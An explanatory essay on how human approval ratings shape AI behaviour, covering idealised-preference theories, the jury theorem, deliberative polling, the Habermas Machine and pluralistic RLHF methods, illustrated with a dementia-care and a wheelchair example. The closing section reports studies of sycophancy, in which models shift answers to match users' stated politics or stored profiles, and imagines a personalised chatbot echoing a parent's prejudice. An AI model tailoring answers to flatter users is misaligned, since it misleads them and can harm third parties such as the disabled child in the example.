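Some philosophers look to what people would want if they had all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the facts to mind. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and would digest milk badly, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

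A rating shows what a rater wants given the facts they have now. It is good evidence of their informed preference only if learning the facts they lack wouldn't change it. On questions about dementia care, ratings from people who have cared for a parent with the condition would therefore deserve more weight than ratings from people who know care homes only from the news.

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same fact can affect people differently depending on how they learn it. One rater might read statistics on kitchen fires and another might watch a film of a man crying in a care home. Even if both eventually learned everything, the order and medium, which the designer of the process chooses, could leave them with opposite wishes. Full information also doesn't guarantee decency, because a cruel person's desires might survive it.

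In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer, rather than a better-informed version of oneself, would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experience, has no attachment to anyone involved, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

Paid raters have one of these qualities, since they usually have no stake in the woman's money or her guilt. But they can't see how her father spends his days. Their votes are evidence of what impartial strangers approve of when they know only what the prompt tells them. Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have every quality on Firth's list and still react differently, leaving the question unanswered. The list also reflects Firth's own view of good judgement, and someone who thinks love for a parent helps a person see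 what a promise means would not require the observer to be detached.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a process of revision called reflective equilibrium. People start with judgements they are confident about, look for principles that explain them, and adjust both until they fit together. A rater might believe that promises to parents are binding and also that nobody should leave a confused man alone with a gas stove. She might reconcile these beliefs by deciding that a promise no longer binds when something happens that neither side foresaw.

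For Rawls, a rating is at most an input to this process. He would start only from judgements people make when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain, so a rating made in a few seconds may not qualify. Critics point out that people who start with different convictions may end with different sets of principles, each coherent. Brandt complained that the process might only rearrange people's prejudices. Someone also has to decide which initial judgements are sound enough to include.

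Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this, so the AI should give him box B.

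A vote for A would be one small clue to what a rater's extrapolated wishes would be. Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolation might produce many possible results or contradict itself. Nobody has carried one out, so nobody knows how much people would agree on. The programmers would also have to decide what counts as becoming the person one wished to be, and that choice could determine the outcome. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adds that the method treats people as black boxes, which makes its conclusions hard to check.

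A developer can't carry out any of these idealisations fully, but can try a partial version, such as having raters read about dementia, hear from carers and residents, or take a week to decide. If support for A then fell from 70% to 40%, all four accounts would give reason to distrust the original score. If it stayed at 70%, the score would have passed one test, though the developer would still have chosen what the raters read.

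### The case for the crowd

A group can also judge better than its members without anyone becoming wiser. The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem mentioned earlier, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It assumes that:

- a question has two possible answers, and one is correct;
- each judge has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, and p is above one half;
- the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake makes nobody else's more likely;
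- everyone votes for the answer they believe is correct.

For an odd number of judges n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. This probability rises with n and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | 51% of the time | 40% of the time |
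|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% | 74% | less than 0.1% |

The crowd has other advantages. When people estimate a quantity, their errors can cancel out. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair and found that the middle guess was within 1% of its true weight. Crowds can also benefit from a few knowledgeable members. If 900 of 1,000 raters guess at random between two answers and the other 100 know the right one, the expected vote is 550 to 450 in its favour.

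On moral questions, the best argument for asking a crowd may be that it dilutes self-interest. The woman may want to be rid of an exhausting duty, and the owner of a care home may want customers. Neither has much influence in a pool of 1,000 strangers, most of whom gain nothing from either answer. The pool may also include a nurse, a son who broke the same promise, and a woman whose daughter kept it despite great hardship.

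The benefits of such variety have limits. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites work by Landemore, who argues that cognitive diversity makes inclusive deliberation outperform small groups of experts. But it also cites Benson's finding that the returns from diversity diminish as problems become larger and more complex.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The theorem's independence assumption is hard to meet. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth because something misleads them all, perhaps a scandal that has distorted everyone's view of care homes. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of 101 raters is right about 80% of the time, rather than the 98% that independence would give, and adding raters doesn't improve this.

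Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a related result in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). If all jurors rely on the same body of evidence, even an unlimited number of them can do no better than that evidence allows. Raters are often in this position because they read the same prompt and the same two answers, usually with the same instructions. If one answer is written more warmly than the other, its tone can sway all of them in the same direction.

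A lopsided vote doesn't show that the raters are competent, either. The theorem predicts a 70 to 30 split for A if A is right and each rater has a 70% chance of being right, but also if B is right and each rater has a 30% chance. In 1958, a larger jury would have been more likely to condemn interracial marriage.

For factual questions, a developer can estimate raters' competence by mixing in items with known answers. The father's case has no known answer. Comparing raters with each other measures their agreement, not their competence, and comparing them with the company's staff assumes the staff are right.

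Philosophers also disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, found that 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, while 26% favoured anti-realism. If realism is true, the theorem can apply to moral questions, but nobody knows which of them people answer correctly more often than chance.

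If moral realism is false, raters can still be right or wrong about what they would endorse after reflection. A rater who picks A might change their mind after spending one night with a frightened man who no longer recognises his home. A majority could predict this considered view better than one person could. But if reflection could lead raters equally well to either answer, there is no correct answer for them to find, and the case for letting the majority decide has to be that it is fair.

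Many disagreements combine questions of fact and questions of value. A crowd that includes nurses might judge well whether the father would be safer in a care home. But raters who agree on that can still disagree about how much his safety should count against a promise.

### Whether people judge others by better standards than their own

Approval training might produce a model that behaves better than its raters, because people often hold others to standards they don't meet themselves. A rater who lies may still mark down a chatbot for lying.

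Several experiments support this. Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues (1997) let people divide an attractive task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger, as reported in *In a Very Different Voice*. Most took the attractive task, though few called that the most moral choice. When the researchers offered a coin, about nine in ten of those who said they had tossed it still got the better task. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2007) found that people judged this kind of selfish assignment more harshly when a stranger made it than when they made it themselves.

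The gap between moral judgment and behavior appears among professional ethicists too. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reported that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, but 37% had eaten it at their last evening meal. For professors outside philosophy, the figures were 19% and 45%. A model trained on the ethicists' verdicts would be stricter about meat than the ethicists were in practice, which is an improvement only if their verdict is right.

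*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports a survey in which 76% of people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy cars programmed this way but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers at all costs. A developer who trained a car on human ratings would therefore get different behavior depending on whether the raters were asked to judge as citizens or as customers.

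However, people don't always apply better standards when they judge others. Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people were as lenient towards a member of their own group as towards themselves, even when the experimenters had just created the group. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had students in 16 cities play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. In some cities, players paid to punish generous contributors about as heavily as they punished people who gave little.

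The Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage were also judging other people's conduct. Distance from a case removes a rater's self-interest, but it can also remove sympathy. A rater who picks A expects the woman to provide years of care that the rater will never provide. The evidence therefore supports approval ratings most where people share a sound standard and are tempted to break it, as with honesty or dividing rewards fairly. It gives little support where the standard is a prejudice, or where upholding it requires no sacrifice from the rater.

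### What information and discussion change

If uninformed people's errors cancelled out, informing the public would change the overall result little. Scott Althaus tested this in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), using American election surveys that also quizzed people on political facts. He estimated how opinion varied with knowledge among people of the same age, income, education and so on. He then calculated how the public would have answered if everyone had known as much as the best-informed people with the same characteristics.

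Many of the simulated results differed from the real ones by several percentage points, and in some the majority switched sides. Errors didn't cancel out, partly because some social groups knew much less about politics than others and uninformed people tended to lean the same way. The method can't show for certain that knowledge caused the differences. People who follow politics closely may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't record, and knowing how government works doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of right and wrong.

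Martin Gilens addressed the problem of causation with experiments. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), he gave some randomly chosen respondents a relevant fact, such as that crime had fallen or that foreign aid takes less than one cent of every dollar the US government spends. Those told about crime were less supportive of increasing prison spending, and those told about aid were less likely to want it cut. The facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics in general. So hiring well-educated raters won't make up for a missing fact about dementia care, though such raters may make good use of the fact if they are given it.

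Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, adds discussion to an opinion poll. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. For *America in One Room*, in September 2019, just over 520 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Opinion changed much less in a control group that didn't attend.

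Shifts of about 40 points in a few days mean that an ordinary poll can be a poor guide to considered opinion. Participants from both parties moved away from positions associated with their own side, so the discussion didn't convert everyone to one ideology. But the organisers chose the briefing materials and experts, and the poll shows only that people held the later opinions after hearing more, not that those opinions were wiser.

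Discussion has its own distortions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* notes a long-standing criticism that society's inequalities of power, status and information carry over into real deliberation and favour some speakers over others. If the father's relatives discussed his care, he would probably have the least influence on the result.

### Asking people which values are wiser

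Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect people's considered values without holding a meeting. They recruited 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried.

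GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. When someone offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It summarised their answers on a "values card". Under "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, a chatbot should look for signs of real interest and for chances to guide users towards their passions. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, and merging duplicates left 85 values.

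Next, participants compared the values. The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance the old one with another concern. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people moving from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, or answered "not sure".

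When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 100 arrows and only one small cycle. They found the leading values with PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than values that were themselves judged wiser than others. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

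About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. One result also suggests that a crowd can recognise the wisdom of a few experienced members without anyone naming them as experts, though it is a single example. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, a participant mentioned having had or considered one. The value these participants named most often, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those conversations. Its PageRank position rose as the researchers added more people's judgements, while its position in a simple vote count slipped slightly.

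The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. In one, a person moves from valuing discipline to valuing curiosity after realising that curiosity can do more for personal growth. Participants who agreed may have been responding to the story's unsupported claim about psychology. A fairer test would also show them a story in which someone learns the value of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants.

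The format also affects which moral views survive. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. Her card said that a chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists in a false religion, and finally accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The winning value in that part of the graph stresses each person's own faith and conscience. The researchers present this as reaching the value beneath an ideological statement, but her claim that abortion kills someone has disappeared. This is a clear case of idealisation bringing in its designers' values, because their cards record what people attend to when they choose and have no place for a claim about who has rights.

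The researchers also overstate one result. They showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix describes this as 89% endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, but people can accept a result as fair without agreeing with it, as a losing candidate might after an election. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether such a model would give better advice to the woman with the ageing father.

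### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator through which people respond to one another. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

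Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model then drafted 16 group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. It repeated this process to produce several winning statements for the group. Members rated and ranked these, wrote criticisms of the one they liked best, and then ranked revised statements.

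The system therefore relies on approval ratings, and its reward model even uses the Bradley–Terry formula. But standard RLHF pools everyone's choices, whereas this system predicts each person's ranking separately and then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that near-duplicate candidates can't distort. People also rate the final statements after seeing an attempt to combine their view with other people's.

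In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with statements by a group member who had been trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges rated the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

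Participants preferred the statements revised after criticism 64% to 68% of the time, and a further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw the revisions later. Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Reading each other's opinions without a mediator had no such effect, so the change came from more than exposure to other views. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

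The treatment of minorities is the most relevant result for enlightened values. A text-analysis model placed each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After criticism, their weight in the written compromise rose to 0.36, slightly more than their share of the group.

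Participants' own views moved the other way, on average towards the majority's position. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. So a minority can get generous treatment in the text and still lose supporters. Minority members may have heard better arguments, or they may have given in to a statement that appeared to speak for everyone. The experiment can't show which happened, and only the first would be a move towards enlightened values.

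Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the system doesn't check facts, so participants reflected and heard other views but got new information only from one another.

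Critics have mostly questioned the goal of agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so decided in advance that democracy aims at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

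Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises how little the participants do, since they write and rate alone and never argue with each other directly. A language model drafted the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was sensible, but it means the experiments provide little evidence of how the system would handle a group whose majority is hostile to one of its members.

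How participants saw the machine may also have affected the results. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that people may trust such a system because it seems objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, raise the problem of giving people equal votes even when their stakes differ. If the father and four neighbours discussed where he should live, the system would give his ranking the same weight as each of theirs.

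In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers can change the rule that combines the rankings, for example to amplify minority voices. Researchers tried several rules with an earlier version of the system, from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Tessler and colleagues see the ability to change the rule as a strength because the choice is visible, but it is still a choice about fairness that someone has to make before the deliberation begins.

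Other AI systems have treated minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every language model tested wrote summaries that represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. These models summarised opinions directly, without the Habermas Machine's simulated vote or round of criticism.

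Even an accurate mediator may not help a minority that lacks power. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI reworded the juniors' private views and posted them to the group, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because a machine had written them. When the AI instead raised its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less isolated.

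High ratings for a group statement don't show that the discussion behind it was good, since people also approve of what flatters them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) therefore recommends judging such systems by the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. Quality is harder to measure, but a developer could test whether participants can state the other side's best argument, know more relevant facts than before, and hold the same view a month later.

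Deliberation is also slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States took 20 years to produce a rule, though doctors and patients widely praised it. The Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes per question, but a developer has thousands of contested questions and people have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save participants the effort of reading and replying, but they would miss the arguments that might have changed their minds. A representative for the woman's father could report that he never wanted to live in a care home, but it would have to guess what he would have said after hearing about the gas.

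## Ways to use ratings without a single majority score

Public deliberation is too slow to settle most of the questions people ask a chatbot, so developers will keep relying on ordinary ratings. Researchers have proposed several ways to use those ratings without turning them into one score that follows the larger group.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to explain to his daughter why a boy in her class uses a wheelchair. Answer A calls the boy brave and says she should be grateful for her own health and especially kind to him. Answer B says the wheelchair is how he gets around and suggests she ask him to play. Of 100 raters, 70 approve of A. The other 30, many of them disabled, find A demeaning because it treats the boy as someone to pity.

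| Answer | Approval among the 70 | Approval among the 30 | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (brave, deserves kindness) | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| B (just how he gets around) | 60% | 90% | 69 |

When they have to choose, all 70 pick A and all 30 pick B. A standard reward model therefore scores A higher. If a model started with no preference and was trained on that reward with a light KL penalty, it would end up giving A almost every time. Counting approvals would also put A first, by one vote.

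### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that standard training follows the Borda rule, also proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the simplest version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training fits

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

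where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical model, divides the probability among a fixed set of scores, so it can represent two separate camps.

For answer A, a well-fitted categorical model would predict a high score with 70% probability and a very low one with 30%. The developer could treat that split as a warning and have someone review the answer. It could also train on the low end of each answer's predicted scores, such as the 1st percentile, which would favour B if the raters who don't approve of B only find it a little cold.

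The researchers tested this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels that had led a standard reward model to prefer the harmful answer in 25% of test pairs. Using the 1st percentile reduced this to 20% with the bell curve and 13% with the categorical model, while accuracy at predicting the more helpful answer fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on using the spread this way, because without the 1st percentile the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did, in 31% and 32% of pairs.

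The method also detected that the data mixed two criteria, without being given that information. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in scores when all the labels concerned helpfulness, 77% when they all concerned harmlessness, and 53% when the data mixed the two.

But the experiment mixed labelling criteria, not social groups, and real ratings can leave the source of disagreement unclear. From a 70 to 30 split, the model learns that the fraction in the formula is about 0.52. That value is equally consistent with raters disagreeing about A and agreeing about B, or the reverse. The developer needs comparisons with many other answers to tell which one is contested. Even then, the spread doesn't show who objects or why. Using the 1st percentile also means that a group only slightly larger than 1% of raters could block an answer.

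### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrow an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well it serves whoever it serves worst. Their method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refit each model to its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
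3. While tuning the language model, keep checking which group currently gets the lowest average reward, and train towards that group's reward model with the usual KL penalty.

The developer has to know which ratings came from the same person but doesn't need to know anyone's age, race or disability.

In the wheelchair case, suppose each group's reward model scores an answer by the share of the group that approves of it. If the chatbot always gave A, the 30 objectors would have a reward of 0, so training would push it towards B. But if it always gave B, the 70 would have the lower reward, 0.6 against the objectors' 0.9. Without a KL penalty, the two groups' rewards are equal when the chatbot gives A 23% of the time, so the father might still be told that his daughter should pity her classmate.

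That figure also depends on a comparison between the groups that can't be inferred from their choices. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 0.3 to both of the minority's scores wouldn't change its predicted choices. But it would make the minority look better off and raise A's share from 23% to 46%. Whoever puts the groups' scores on a common scale therefore decides how much protection each group receives.

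Alternatives are worth trying because a single reward model can fail a minority badly. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a model fits a group worse the more the group's preferences differ from everyone else's and the smaller the group's share of the ratings. They also had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters with opposing preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

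In one comparison, a chatbot tuned with MaxMin beat the untuned model 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards. A chatbot tuned with a single reward model, on data split ten to one in favor of the larger group, did so 45% of the time. That gap overstates MaxMin's benefit because the researchers trained its group reward models on an even split of raters, and a single reward model trained on an even split reached 52%. The comparison also used only 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

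Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the worst-served group is small. They repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin served both groups comparably only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings. The 30 objectors to answer A might supply enough ratings, but a group of three probably wouldn't.

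Their alternative lets each group benefit from the others' ratings. A shared layer, trained on everyone's ratings, reduces each answer to a few features, and each group then has its own weights for those features. The table shows how well the tuned models satisfied the minority in two tasks. A model that knew both groups' true preferences would score 0.81 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths answers, MaxMin | Maths answers, SharedRep |
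|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep helped most when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. On maths, MaxMin had better scores and win rates once the minority reached 15%, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that SharedRep "dominates" on win rate. The groups in these tests were also designed to share a preference, either for short reviews or for correct sums. But perhaps only the 30 react to the pity in answer A, and a layer trained mostly on other people's ratings might then barely capture it.

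Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also fit a separate reward model to each cluster of preferences, a method they call Preference-Aware RLHF. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate models predicted the raters' choices 67.9% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a single model, and the gap between the best and worst served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They call one group the majority, but all three had 20 members. The study therefore shows that pooling incompatible tastes makes a poor reward model, but it doesn't test how much a larger group would dominate.

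Gopinadh and colleagues scored answers but did not tune a chatbot. Their method would produce one reward model that favours A and another that favours B, and someone would still have to choose between them when the father asks his question.

### Giving each group a share of the decisions

A minority that loses on one question could win on another. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies voting rules meant to ensure that if 30% of voters agree on every question, they get their way on about 30% of the questions.

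One such rule, proportional approval voting, scores each possible set of decisions and picks the one with the most points. Each voter adds one point for the first decision in the set that they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Suppose parents ask ten questions like the father's, and each group approves only of its own favourite answer. The rule would give the majority's answer seven times and the minority's three times, because an eighth win for the majority would add 70/8 = 8.75 points, while a third win for the minority adds 30/3 = 10.

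Proportional voting rules would fix a problem Feffer and colleagues found with averaging moral priorities, which gives a minority less influence than its share of the population. Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine data by training one model for each of 197 countries and having the models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen to divide them. They also trained a single model on equal samples from every country. Its choice matched that of a simple approval count in 84% of the dilemmas, so balancing the data did not produce a proportional compromise. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more evenly.

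This rule counts every decision equally, which is a problem for a chatbot. The 30 might win on the length of recipes and lose whenever an answer concerns their dignity. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance as an extension, but the developer would then need to know which questions matter to whom. Proportional approval voting also requires all the questions in advance. Another rule, sequential Phragmén, can handle questions as they arrive but offers a weaker guarantee. Under either rule, voters can gain by misreporting what they approve of.

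### Letting the designer choose a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new piece of text. It uses the text, the rater's past judgements, and recorded traits such as age, race and politics. The designer describes who should fill each seat on an imaginary jury, usually of twelve. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's verdict, and reports the decision of the median jury.

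Suppose that 20 of the 100 raters are disabled. Of these, 18 object to answer A, as do 12 of the other 80. If the designer reserves four of the twelve jury seats for disabled jurors, about five members of a typical jury will object, and A will pass. If the designer reserves seven seats instead, about seven will object, and A will fail, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the system's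 verdicts.

That result shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The jurors are also only predictions, and they never talk to each other. A real disabled juror might have changed other jurors' minds by explaining what is wrong with being called brave for going to school.

Outsiders can inspect the jury, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model. The software can even find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse a verdict. But a designer could use the same tool to pack the jury. Gordon and colleagues describe their method as progress in the hands of a "well-intentioned actor". A designer who picks jurors for the verdicts they will give is using them, in Coyne's terms, as an extension.

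### Rewarding approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours whatever people approve of despite usually disagreeing with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system through which users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections to misleading posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described it in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the project's original title. Users rate whether a note is helpful, and the algorithm predicts each rating as

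predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall average, i(user) is how generously the user rates, and f(user) and f(note) place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from the ratings. This scale often resembles left and right. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and a note normally appears in public only if its i(note) reaches about 0.4. The fit penalises i(note) more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so a note that only one side likes gets a low i(note).

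A simplified version for two clear-cut groups would average their approval rates, regardless of group size. Answer A would score 50% (100% and 0%) and B would score 75% (60% and 90%), so B would win. A stricter version multiplies the rates, which gives 0 for A and 0.54 for B.

This protection works only if the groups the algorithm finds are the ones that matter. Suppose it divides raters into left and right, and the 30 objectors are split evenly between them. Approval would be 70% for A and 69% for B on each side, so A would win. Disabled people are a minority within every political camp, so a system that looks for agreement between the camps could miss their objection.

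Evidence from Community Notes is encouraging on matters of fact. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was closer to an eighth, because notes often appear after most of the sharing has happened.

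Requiring agreement across viewpoints also keeps a lot from being published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people had written never reached the public. A social network can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give the father some answer. If bridging were used to train its answers on divisive subjects, the chatbot might learn to give vague ones that offend nobody.

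### Leaving the ratings unaggregated

A personalised chatbot would learn each user's preferences and answer accordingly, so users would not have to share one answer. Gârbacea, who criticises training for an "average user", argues that personalisation serves minorities better without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for tailoring a model's output to individual users.

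Her claim that nobody loses holds for the length or formality of an answer. But the answer to the father's question also affects the boy in the wheelchair, who has no say in how the chatbot is personalised. If the chatbot were personalised to the father's preference for A, his daughter would go to school with the attitude that the 30 raters found demeaning.

Personalisation can also confirm a prejudice that no group of raters would have approved. Suppose the father has complained in earlier chats that disabled children hold back the class, and has given a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agreed. A model trained on his approval alone might suggest that his daughter keep her distance from the boy. When ratings are pooled, other people can at least mark down a prejudiced answer that one person likes.

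Models already show some of this tendency. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' political answers shifted sharply when users claimed to be conservative Republicans. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real users' past conversations and found that stored user profiles increased agreement the most. Neither study measured whether users became more prejudiced as a result.

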